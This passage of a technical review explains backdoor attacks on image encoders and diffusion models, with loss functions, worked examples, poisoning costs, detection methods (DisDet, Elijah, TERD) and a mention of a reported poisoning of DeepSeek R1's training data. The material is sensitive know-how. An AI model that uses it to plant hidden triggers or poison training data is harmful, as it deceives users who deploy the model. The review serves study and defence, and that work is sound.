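# Backdoor attacks on the representations of self-supervised and diffusion models

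## Backdoors, learned representations and diffusion models

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. The idea first took hold in image classification. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on such attacks, traces it to BadNets, which produced image classifiers that did well on test data but could misread a stop sign with a simple visual mark on it.

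Later attacks plant backdoors in other kinds of model. Some target diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Others target encoders, networks that turn a picture or a text into a list of numbers, called its representation, which other software uses to compute a label or a new picture. In *BadRSSD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine the two by attacking the representation inside a diffusion model, and argue that this is stealthier than attacking the generated image directly. Whether they are right depends partly on what "the representation" means in each case and on what the attacker has hidden there.

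### Trigger, binding and harm

Accounts of backdoors tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

- *Where does the trigger sit?* It can be a patch of pixels in a picture, a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts, or a word or character in a text prompt.
- *Where does training bind it?* The attacker's training objective can tie the trigger to a final output, such as a label or a finished picture (an output-level attack), or to an internal representation (a representation-level attack).
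- *Where does the harm appear?* A user may meet it as a wrong picture, as a wrong label, or in some later task that the attacker never touched.

BadNets trains a classifier to output a chosen wrong label when a trigger appears in an image's pixels. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) also puts the trigger in the pixels but ties it to an encoder's output vector, so the wrong label appears only in classifiers that other people build on the encoder. An attack on an image generator's text encoder puts the trigger in the prompt and ties it to the prompt's representation, and the harm appears in the generated image. An attack can also target both the representation and the finished image, as in the work of Wang and colleagues, whose training objective has a term for each.

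One photograph and one patch are enough to separate the place of the trigger from the place of the binding. Suppose an encoder sums up each picture in two numbers (real ones use far more) and gives a certain photograph of a dog the representation (0.9, 0.1). Pictures of trucks lie around (0.1, 0.9). An attacker now adds a small square of noise to the lower right corner of the dog photograph:

$$x_p = x_0 + M \odot T$$

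Here $x_0$ is the photograph, $T$ is the pattern, and $M$ is a mask that equals 1 in the corner and 0 everywhere else, so that multiplying pixel by pixel ($\odot$) leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The pattern barely changes a clean encoder's output, which for the patched dog might be (0.88, 0.12). A backdoored encoder still maps the original photograph to (0.9, 0.1) but maps the patched one to (0.12, 0.88), among the trucks.

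The encoder received only pixels. The attacker hid an association between the patch and the trucks' region inside it, but the patch itself stays visible in the corner of the image. Wang and colleagues add their trigger to the picture using the formula above, with a noise patch in the lower right corner, although they write that the trigger sits in the model's latent space, the space in which its representations lie. Their description fits the association rather than the trigger. Other triggers also enter through the input but can be much harder to notice than a patch. Reese and colleagues list changes to an image's low frequencies that people can hardly see, and "semantic" triggers, such as the presence of a red car, that require no editing.

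### Encoders and contrastive training

Most of the encoders at issue come from self-supervised learning, which means training on unlabelled data with a task made from the data itself. A popular task is contrastive learning. In SimCLR, the example that Jia and colleagues use, the training program takes a batch of $N$ pictures and makes two altered copies of each, by random cropping, blurring and the like. The network then learns to give the two copies of one picture similar vectors, and copies of different pictures dissimilar ones. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of the same picture, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

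$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the vector for copy $i$, which SimCLR computes from the representation with a small extra network. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity: 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles. The constant $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The numerator measures how close copy $i$ lies to its partner, and the denominator adds up its closeness to every other copy in the batch, partner included.

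With two pictures there are four copies, so each copy is compared with one partner from the same picture and two copies of the other picture. With $\tau = 0.5$, if the partner has similarity 1 and the other two have similarity 0, the fraction is about 0.79 and the loss about 0.24. If all three have the same similarity, the fraction is one third and the loss about 1.10. Training pushes the network from the second case towards the first.

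The contrastive loss uses no labels and doesn't fix where pictures of dogs should lie in the representation space. It specifies only which pictures should be near each other. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) attributes the weakness to this property. An attacker can change the geometry of the space without directly manipulating any decision about classes, and a defence that looks for suspicious labels has none to inspect.

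CLIP applies the same idea across two encoders, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to place each image's representation near that of its own text and far from those of the other texts in the batch.

To build a classifier, a user can freeze the encoder's weights, run some labelled pictures through it, and train a small downstream classifier on the resulting vectors. With CLIP, they need no labelled pictures. They write a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choose the class whose sentence has the vector closest to the picture's. Either way, the picture affects the decision only through its vector. A user who trains a dog-or-truck classifier on clean data with the backdoored encoder above will therefore get the answer "truck" for the patched dog, and inspecting the classifier's training data would not explain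 why.

### How a diffusion model learns

Training a diffusion model has two parts, which Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, set out in their standard form. One part damages a clean picture $x_0$ by mixing it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from near 1 towards 0 as the step $t$ rises. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.81$, the mixture is 0.9 times the picture plus about 0.44 times the noise. At 0.01, it is 0.1 times the picture plus 0.995 times the noise, and a viewer could make out almost nothing.

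The other part is the denoiser, a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ that receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates the noise. Training lowers its average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t, x_0, \varepsilon}\, \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, uses the denoiser to estimate what to remove, removes some of it, and repeats until an image is left. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image because it needs far less computation. A separate network handles the compression and expands the result.

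A trigger can enter a diffusion model through the starting noise or, in a text-to-image system, through the prompt. Wang and colleagues attack self-supervised diffusion models that denoise in a low-dimensional latent space. These models learn to represent pictures as well as generate them, so an input picture can also carry the trigger.

The location of the representation is less obvious in a diffusion model than in an encoder, which has one output vector. Xu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model's useful internal information is scattered across layers, noise steps and attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate one piece of the input to another), and that researchers extract it differently for different tasks. Anyone who claims to have attacked "the representation layer" of such a model has to specify which vector they mean.

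### Who can plant a backdoor

Attackers plant backdoors through data poisoning or training manipulation. In data poisoning, the attacker only adds altered examples to the training data, and the victim trains the model. In training manipulation, the attacker runs the training or edits the weights directly. Reese and colleagues also describe a rarer variant in which the attacker alters the network's architecture, for instance by building in a malicious pooling layer.

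A data poisoner has to work with the victim's loss, and must choose examples from which the model will learn the association during ordinary training. But an attacker who controls the training can add a term to the loss that pulls the representations of patched pictures towards a chosen one. BadEncoder and BadRSSD both assume this stronger attacker.

Poisoning requires less access, though, and it can be cheap. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains expire. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich showed in 2023 that someone who buys these domains could replace the images at those addresses. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, puts the cost of controlling 0.01% of a dataset this way at about 60 dollars. Whether such a small share is enough depends on the model and the attack. Reese and colleagues mention high success at 0.005%, but do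 not say whether the figure applies to image encoders.

Victims of training manipulation download the compromised model. Jia and colleagues consider two attackers: a provider who releases a tampered encoder, and a third party who takes a clean encoder, plants a backdoor and republishes it, for example on GitHub. Neither accesses the user's data or takes part in the user's training. Wang and colleagues assume the same two attackers.

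People who download models are exposed because the tests available to them can miss a backdoor. In the scenario of Wang and colleagues, users measure a model's performance on clean data and deploy it if that performance is good enough, but the attacker deliberately preserves clean performance. Users often cannot see the training data and code, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet outside models and datasets fully. A single backdoored encoder can also be used in many products.

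Users who scan a model for backdoors may do so too early to find them. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on pretrained image models that stays dormant until the user adapts the model by prompt learning, a way to customise a model with few resources. In one test, images containing the trigger produced the attacker's target 0.10% of the time before adaptation, the same rate as in a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards. Two well-known detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified all six poisoned models as clean. The attack works only if the user chooses prompt learning and follows the provider's advice on matching labels, which considerably limits where it applies.

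### Measuring a backdoor

Evaluations of backdoored classifiers should report both attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. ASR is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target label, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model labels correctly.

For example, on a test set of 1,000 pictures, 100 from each of ten classes, a clean model might label 920 correctly and a backdoored one 915. Clean accuracy then drops from 92.0% to 91.5%, a difference that would concern few users. When the patch is added to the 900 pictures that do not show trucks, the backdoored model labels 891 of them "truck", an ASR of 99%. The clean model does so for 9, which gives a baseline of 1%. A broken model that answered "truck" to everything would have an ASR of 100%, but its clean accuracy would be only 10%. Jia and colleagues report results similar to the backdoored model's, with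 an ASR of 99% in one test and a loss of clean accuracy that mostly stays within one percentage point.

Image generators give no labels to count, so Wang and colleagues use two other measures. For triggered inputs they take the mean squared error (MSE) between the generated picture $\hat{x}$ and the target $x^*$, over all $n$ pixel values:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{x}_i - x^*_i)^2$$

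Two attacks can have the same average MSE but fail at different rates. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If every triggered picture from one attack is off by 0.1 at every pixel, the average MSE is 0.01 and every picture is close to the target. If another attack matches the target perfectly in 95 out of 100 pictures and produces unrelated images with an MSE of 0.2 each in the other 5, its average is also 0.01, but it fails one time in twenty.

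The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the quality of ordinary generation. A standard image-recognition network converts a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones into vectors, and the FID compares the averages and spread of the two sets of vectors. A lower FID is better. The value depends on the number of pictures and the choice of real ones, so FIDs from different experiments are rarely comparable.

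None of these numbers measures how hard a backdoor is to detect. A good FID means only that the user's acceptance test will not expose the attack. A defender who searches for triggers or compares the suspect encoder with others is running a different test, and an attack may evade one test but not the other.

### Evidence from models in public use

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a learned, trigger-activated backdoor in an image encoder or diffusion model that people used outside research. Reese and colleagues wrote in January that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". Their programme's detectors had been run on models from public repositories and had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Hershkovitz presents four prominent "real-world" cases of data poisoning, but none is a counterexample. Two are research demonstrations: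 the purchase of dataset domains and a study of corrupted data on warfarin doses. The other two, Microsoft's Tay chatbot and a Russian-linked network of fake news sites, happened outside research but involved no trigger. Help Net Security reports no known use of BadBone in deployed systems.

The closest thing to a real case involves a language model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories that later went into its training. If so, one person poisoned the training data of a widely used model. But Pliny co-wrote the account they cite, and they give the episode only a sentence or two.

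Attackers are known to put ordinary malware on model-sharing sites. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads them, from a backdoor, which is a conditional behaviour that the model's weights have learned. A fake OpenAI model that topped the trending list of Hugging Face, the largest such site, in May 2026 was a case of malware. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads, a count that the attackers may have inflated, and traces the harm to a loader script that fetched a data-stealing program.

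*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in late November. The scan found five malicious language models with 2,428 downloads in total. One group of these looks more like a backdoor because it responds to a trigger phrase, but the phrase works through the chat template, a small program that formats the user's text before the model receives it, and not through anything learned in the weights.

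This record is less reassuring than it may seem. Düzgün's tool inspects templates and surplus bytes, so it would miss a backdoor in the weights. Reese and colleagues examined the models themselves, but they also found that statistical analysis of weights is much less effective on large networks. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that SafeTensors, a file format that keeps malicious code out of model files, does not prevent malicious behaviour. The sharing sites also have no common procedure for verifying that a model is what its publisher released.

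## How BadDiffusion ties a trigger to the generated image

BadDiffusion, one of the first two backdoor attacks on diffusion models, exploits users' trust in downloaded models. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) assumes an attacker who controls the training, including the loss, and publishes the resulting image generator. The generator produces one picture chosen by the attacker whenever its starting noise contains the trigger. In a demonstration on a face generator, the trigger is a pair of eyeglasses and the chosen picture is a cat.

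### A second noising process

The ordinary noising process ends in pure noise with an average of zero. BadDiffusion keeps this process for most of the training data and uses a different one for the poisoned share:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x'_0 + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\, r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon$$

Here $x'_0$ is the target image, the cat, and $r$ is a training picture with the trigger pasted onto it. The middle term is the only addition to the ordinary formula. Its weight grows as the target's weight shrinks, so the cat gradually fades into the face with eyeglasses while the noise increases. At the last step, the image is noise centred on $r$ instead of on zero.

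For example, a pixel inside the trigger might have the value 0.5 in the trigger and −0.6 in the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.81$ the pixel averages 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.49, still close to the target. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$ it averages 0.1 × (−0.6) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.39. By the last step it averages almost exactly 0.5, whereas a clean pixel would average 0. The noise has the same spread in both processes, so only the mean distinguishes a triggered starting point from a clean one.

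The trigger is the same in every $r$, while the rest of $r$ comes from a different training picture each time. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds only the trigger to ordinary noise.

Chou and colleagues give two different weights for $r$. Their definition of the loss uses $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ instead of the $1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ that appears in their full derivation and in later papers that restate the attack. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.81$, the weight would be 0.44 instead of 0.1.

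### From triggered noise back to the target

Clean pictures keep the ordinary loss, under which the denoiser has to estimate the noise. For poisoned samples the denoiser has to output the noise plus a share of the trigger picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{poisoned}} = \lVert \varepsilon + c_t\, r - \varepsilon_\theta(x'_t, t) \rVert^2, \qquad c_t = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The number $\alpha_t$ (without the bar) is the value for a single step. Each step adds little noise, so $\alpha_t$ stays close to 1, and $c_t$ is about 0.5 at the noisy end of the process.

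The extra share of $r$ lets the attack work without altering the victim's software. To generate an image, the standard program subtracts a small multiple of the denoiser's output at every step. If that output contains some of the trigger, each step removes a little of the trigger along with the noise.

Suppose generation starts from triggered noise and the example pixel has the value 1.0 when $\bar\alpha_t$ reaches 0.01. With a clean input, the denoiser could not identify the picture under the noise at this stage. But every poisoned training sample had the same picture underneath, so the trigger is enough to identify it. The target contributes −0.06 to the pixel's value and the trigger contributes 0.45, which leaves 0.61 as noise. The denoiser therefore outputs about 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.86, and the program subtracts a small part of that. Over the remaining steps, the pixel's average moves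 from 0.39 through −0.49 to the target's value of −0.6. The same process at every other pixel produces the cat.

The arithmetic depends on the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise. Chou and colleagues designed it for DDPM, an early diffusion model now used as a standard test case, and for DDPM's original sampler. The attack nearly fails with faster samplers. In one setting with a 10% poisoning rate, the error between the generated picture and the target was 0.009 with the original sampler and about 0.13 with three faster ones, compared with 0.148 for a model with no backdoor. According to *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, a later attack by the same three researchers, VillanDiffusion, extends the method to most common kinds of diffusion model and to a range of samplers.

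### What Chou and colleagues measured

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. Chou and colleagues took a clean model released by Google and trained it for 50 more epochs (passes over the data), varying the share of poisoned samples. The table gives their results for two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, with a picture of a hat as the target. FID measures the quality of images generated without the trigger, and MSE measures how far images generated with the trigger are from the hat.

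| Poisoned share | Grey box: FID | Grey box: MSE | Stop sign: FID | Stop sign: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Google's model) | 14.83 | 0.241 | 14.83 | 0.241 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | 8.32 | 0.080 |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.0070 | 7.57 | 0.0043 |
| 20% | 8.89 | 0.000012 | 8.17 | 0.00049 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 0.000015 | 7.77 | 0.000013 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that a 5% share is enough in most settings, but the results in the table support 10% better. For the grey box at 5%, the average error is only a third lower than for a model with no backdoor. SSIM, a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical images, averages 0.31 for the grey box and 0.65 for the stop sign at the same share, which suggests that the average error mixes close matches with complete misses. If each triggered picture either matches the hat or misses it completely, both measures imply that the attack succeeds for about one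 picture in three with the grey box and two in three with the stop sign. At 10%, they imply a success rate of around 97% or 98%.

The attack also worked on larger pictures. On a 256 × 256 face generator, poisoning 20% of the training images reduced the error for the cat from 0.385 to 0.003, and FID improved slightly, from 8.43 to 7.43.

Backdoored versions of Google's model can have a better FID than the original, but they also had 50 extra epochs of training. Chou and colleagues gave a clean copy the same extra training and report an FID of about 28.59, which they call better than 14.83. Since a lower FID is better, either the number or the description is wrong, and it remains unclear how much of the improvement, if any, is due to the backdoor. Still, a user who checks only FID would have no reason to reject the backdoored model, at least at moderate poisoning rates. At a 90% poisoning rate,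 the grey box trigger raises FID to about 19 with the hat as target and to about 55 with another target, while the stop sign trigger leaves it below 8.

Chou and colleagues also found, by accident, a countermeasure that needs little computation. At each step, a sampler can compute the clean image implied by its current noise estimate and clip every pixel to the valid range from −1 to 1. With the grey-box trigger, the hat target and a 20% poisoning rate, clipping raised the error from 0.000012 to 0.109 and left FID unchanged at 8.9. They suspect that clipping weakens the trigger's influence. In the single-pixel example, a denoiser output of 0.86 implies a clean value of (1.0 − 0.995 × 0.86)/0.1, or about 1.4, because the output accounts for only part of the trigger. Clipping reduces this value to 1, which could disrupt the gradual removal of the trigger that the attack depends on. Chou and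 colleagues warn that more advanced attacks may well withstand clipping.

### Other targets in TrojDiff

The other early attack, *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023), can target either a single image, such as Mickey Mouse, or a whole class of images. The class can be one that the model already generates, such as horses in CIFAR-10, or one from outside its training data. When the target is the horse class, triggered noise produces a different horse each time, so nobody could find the backdoor by looking for repeated images.

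Their noising formula resembles BadDiffusion's:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\gamma\varepsilon + \mu), \qquad \mu = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

In TrojDiff, the trigger $\delta$ can be a whole picture, such as Hello Kitty, blended into the noise in proportions set by $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.6$, sampling starts from 0.4 times the trigger plus 0.6 times ordinary noise. This shifts the mean, as in BadDiffusion, and also narrows the spread. According to the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), TrojDiff needs a separate schedule for adding the trigger, whereas BadDiffusion derives one from the ordinary noise schedule.

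Chen and colleagues report that on a dataset of celebrity faces, up to 96.9% of triggered images fell into the target class when that class was part of the training data. When the target class was not in the training data, the success rate was always above 98%. When the target was a single image, the mean squared error was as low as about 0.0001.

To activate TrojDiff as Chen and colleagues describe it, an attacker must control the sampling procedure as well as the starting noise, while BadDiffusion requires control of only the starting noise. TrojDiff's denoiser learns to output the noise alone, without a share of the trigger, so the standard sampling procedure would never remove the trigger. Chen and colleagues therefore use a modified sampling procedure that subtracts it.

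An attacker cannot always supply the noise, because an ordinary image service samples its own and a user who types a prompt has no control over it. Attacks that put the trigger in the prompt avoid this problem. Chou and colleagues also show a more natural attack on inpainting, where a model repairs a damaged picture that the user provides. If the damaged picture contains the trigger, the BadDiffusion model returns the target image instead of the repaired picture.

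### Testing the starting noise

Both attacks move the starting noise away from its usual distribution, and anyone who runs a generator knows what that distribution should be. *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses only this shift to detect attacks. The defender needs to be able to inspect the noise before generation starts, but does not need to examine the model.

The detector sorts all the values in the noise into a histogram with 50 bins and compares it with a histogram of ordinary Gaussian noise using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Two samples of clean noise also differ a little by chance, so the defender scores many clean samples and sets the threshold at the mean score plus three standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, the threshold is 0.031 + 3 × 0.012 = 0.067. The detector classifies noise that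 scores at or above the threshold as poisoned.

The triggers from both attacks scored far above the threshold. TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger averaged 0.183, and the glasses trigger in a version of BadDiffusion that Sui and colleagues trained themselves averaged 0.269. The detector caught 100% of the triggered inputs and let 99.8% of the clean ones through. The gap was wider on celebrity faces, where the triggers scored 0.165 and 0.260 and the threshold was 0.016.

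This is strong evidence that the published triggers were crude, but weaker evidence that noise tests are a dependable defence. Sui and colleagues also trained a trigger that their own test almost always misses. The test examines only inputs, so users cannot use it to check a downloaded model before deploying it.

### Searching the model for its trigger

To judge a model before anyone has used the trigger, a defender has to recover the trigger from the model itself. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, were the first to do so for diffusion models. Their team included all three creators of BadDiffusion. They assume that a backdoored denoiser responds to a shift in its input with a proportional shift in its output, as BadDiffusion's loss requires. The search looks for a pattern $\tau$ with this property at the first step of generation, $T$:

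$$\tau = \arg\min_{\tau} \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\varepsilon_\theta(\varepsilon+\tau,\, T)\big] - \lambda\tau \,\big\rVert$$

Over many draws, the noise estimates average to zero, leaving only the denoiser's response to $\tau$. When $\tau$ is the true trigger, the response of BadDiffusion's denoiser is about half the trigger, which is the $c_t r$ term in its loss. An and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 because that value gave the best detection in trials.

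The defender then adds the recovered pattern to fresh noise, generates 16 images and computes two numbers. One is the average distance between pairs of images, which is small if the model keeps producing the same target. The other measures how noisy the images are, since a clean model tends to produce poor pictures from shifted noise. A classifier trained on clean and backdoored models then uses both numbers to decide whether the model is backdoored. A defender who has only clean models can use a threshold instead.

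An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. The trained classifier was right 100% of the time for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion and about 98% for TrojDiff, though it was never trained on examples from the attack under test. With a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, accuracy ranged from 92% to 100%. The recovered patterns often looked unlike the real triggers. A backdoored model evidently reacts to more patterns than the one its attacker chose, which makes the search easier.

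Elijah can also remove the backdoor. It retrains the model so that noise with the recovered pattern gives the same output that an untouched copy gives for plain noise, while other terms in the loss preserve ordinary generation. On average, this cut the attack success rate by 99% and raised FID by 3%. Without the ordinary training loss, 20 updates disabled the original trigger, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. Further training on clean pictures alone, which a user might do anyway to adapt a model, left the success rate close to 100%.

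An and colleagues also tested attacks trained against their defence. These failed to plant a working backdoor because the attack needs the shift that the defence suppresses. This is good evidence that the trace comes from the design of these attacks rather than from particular triggers.

### Removing the guesswork

Elijah guesses that the multiplier $\lambda$ is 0.5 and assumes that the target is a fixed image. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) object to both in *TERD*. The guess is wrong for TrojDiff, whose multiplier is 0 because the model adds no share of the trigger to its output. It is about right for BadDiffusion with DDPM's standard schedule, although they give BadDiffusion's multiplier as 1 and describe 0.5 as a compromise between the two attacks. Their objection to the fixed target is stronger, because a model that turns triggered noise into images of many different horses gives Elijah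 no repeated image to find.

TERD starts from the observation that all three attacks mix a target, noise and a trigger in the same general way and differ only in the weights. The defender doesn't know how much of the trigger the denoiser's output should contain. To avoid having to guess, TERD runs the denoiser on two inputs, $x^{(1)}_t$ and $x^{(2)}_t$, that contain the same candidate trigger $r$ but different noise, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, and searches for the $r$ that minimises

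$$\big\lVert\, [\varepsilon_\theta(x^{(1)}_t,t)-\varepsilon_1] - [\varepsilon_\theta(x^{(2)}_t,t)-\varepsilon_2] \,\big\rVert - \lambda\lVert r\rVert$$

With the true trigger, each bracket contains the same multiple of $r$, so these terms cancel regardless of the multiple's value. The last term rewards larger patterns and prevents the search from settling on an empty one ($\lambda$ here is a weight).

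The defender doesn't know the target image either, although it is part of both inputs. Near the last noising step, the target contributes so little that TERD can replace it with random noise to make a rough first estimate of the trigger. TERD then generates an image from that estimate in ten quick steps and uses that image in place of the target to refine the estimate.

TERD can use the recovered trigger to test an input or a model. For an input, it checks whether the noise is more probable under the ordinary distribution or under one centred on the trigger. For a model, it computes the KL divergence between those two distributions at each pixel value and takes the mean and variance across the image. Both numbers are needed because a trigger can leave either one small. When the spread is unchanged, a shift of $r$ gives a divergence of $r^2/2$. A trigger that shifts the whole image by 0.5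 has a mean of 0.125 but a variance of 0, whereas a patch that shifts a tenth of the image by 1 has a mean of 0.05 but a variance of 0.0225. For a clean model, the search finds almost no trigger, and both numbers stay near 0.

Mo and colleagues report perfect scores in every main test. On CIFAR-10, TERD classified every input correctly in samples of 50,000, and made no mistakes on 100 clean models and 120 backdoored models per attack. Searching for the trigger took 11 to 25 minutes, less than 1% of the model's training time. The recovered trigger didn't have to be precise. For BadDiffusion, it differed from the real one by about 0.37 per pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. Detection got worse when they made the triggers extremely faint, but so did the ordinary images those models generated.

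They also retested Elijah, using the settings from its original paper and a classifier trained on example models:

| Attack | Clean models that Elijah recognised | Backdoored models that Elijah caught |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 52% |
| TrojDiff | 0% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 3% | 62% |

The 100% for TrojDiff does not show that Elijah can detect the attack, since it flagged every clean model as well. These figures are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect accuracy that An and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from the training examples. Mo and colleagues trained their own classifier on 5 clean models and 50 backdoored ones, all with a single combination of trigger and target, whereas An and colleagues used most of their clean models and every backdoored model from the other attacks. Mo and colleagues add that images generated from Elijah's recovered triggers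 were sometimes of very poor quality. The retest is also a reason to be cautious about TERD's own 100%, because TERD's developers, like Elijah's, chose the models for their own test, and all of them came from three closely related attacks. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) cites newer defences such as UFID, Diff-Cleanse and PureDiffusion.

### Output or representation?

Wang and colleagues classify BadDiffusion and TrojDiff as attacks on generated outputs, and write that earlier work had not exploited a diffusion model's internal representations. Xu and colleagues instead classify BadDiffusion as an attack on internal representations. The argument for this is that the attack changes the learned denoising process. If a diffusion model's representations are spread over its layers and noise steps, as Xu and colleagues say, retraining the denoiser is bound to change some of them.

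Wang and colleagues' label is based on the attacker's objective, while Xu and colleagues' is based on the attack's effects inside the model. BadDiffusion's loss compares only the denoiser's output with a required value. Two networks with different internal vectors would have the same loss if their outputs agreed, so the objective does not constrain those vectors. BadDiffusion does have effects inside the model, but so does almost any backdoor in a model's weights, including BadNets, whose objective involves only class labels. Xu and colleagues' criterion therefore does little to distinguish one attack from another.

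Judged by its training objective, BadDiffusion is an output-level attack, though its loss specifies the denoiser's output at each noise step and never compares a finished picture with the target. The picture results from many of these steps. VillanDiffusion also attacks models that remove noise from compressed images, and this is still an output-level attack. The target there is a point in a latent space, but that point is the model's output, which a separate network expands into the picture.

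Whether an attack targets outputs or representations matters less for detection than Wang and colleagues suggest. They argue that an attack on representations can escape defences that look for anomalies in a model's outputs, and report that BadRSSD resists leading defences. Of the three defences discussed here, only Elijah examines generated images, and it first finds the trigger through the shift it causes in the noise. DisDet measures that shift in the input, and TERD reconstructs it from the denoiser. BadDiffusion is exposed mainly because its trigger shifts the starting noise, whose correct distribution is known. A representation-level attack that shifted the starting noise would leave the same trace, but an output-level attack with a different kind of trigger might not.

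## How BadEncoder hides a backdoor in an image encoder's features

An image encoder takes an ordinary picture as input, so a defender has no starting noise to test for a backdoor. BadEncoder's trigger is a white square in the lower right corner of the picture. In the main experiments, the square measures 10 × 10 pixels on a 32 × 32 pixel image, almost a tenth of the area. Jia and colleagues train the encoder to link this square with a class of pictures that the attacker chooses.

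### Shadow data, reference images and three losses

The attacker starts from a clean encoder $f$ and trains a copy of it, $f'$, using two sets of pictures. The shadow data, $D$, are unlabelled pictures of any kind, used unchanged as ordinary inputs and with the square pasted on as triggered ones. The reference images, $R$, show the target class. If the attacker wants triggered pictures to be classified as trucks, one photograph of a truck from the internet can be enough. The attacker needs nothing from the people who will later use the encoder, but has to guess what they will use it for, because a classifier without a truck class cannot output "truck".

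For one trigger $e$ and one target class, the training objective has these three terms:

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|\,|R|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{r \in R} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big), \qquad L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity and $x \oplus e$ is the image $x$ with the trigger pasted on. Each term has a minus sign, so it falls as the vectors being compared become more alike, and reaches its minimum of −1 when they point in the same direction.

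Minimising $L_0$ pulls triggered pictures towards the reference image, and minimising $L_1$ keeps the reference image where the clean encoder put it. Jia and colleagues call the weighted sum of these two the effectiveness loss. $L_2$ is the utility loss, which keeps ordinary pictures in their old places. The attacker minimises

$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

with both weights set to 1 in the main experiments. Every term compares one vector with another, and none contains a label or any part of a classifier. By the test of the training objective, BadEncoder is a clear case of a representation-level attack.

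### How a clean classifier inherits the backdoor

Take the two-number encoder from the earlier example, which gives a dog the vector (0.9, 0.1) and the same dog with the square (0.88, 0.12), and suppose that it places the reference truck at (0.1, 0.9). The similarity that enters $L_0$ is then

$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.1 + 0.12 \times 0.9}{0.888 \times 0.906} \approx 0.24$$

where the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Before training, the copy is identical to the original, so $L_1$ and $L_2$ are both −1 and the total is −2.24. An encoder that moves the patched dog to (0.12, 0.88) and leaves everything else alone brings $L_0$ to almost −1 and the total to almost −3, the lowest value possible.

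A user then downloads this encoder and trains a dog-or-truck classifier on clean, correctly labelled photographs. Because $L_2$ keeps the vectors of those photographs where the clean encoder would have put them, training produces the same classifier as it would with the clean encoder. Suppose this classifier subtracts the vector's first number from its second and outputs "truck" when the result is positive.

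| Picture | Encoder | Vector | Second minus first | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | either | (0.9, 0.1) | −0.80 | dog |
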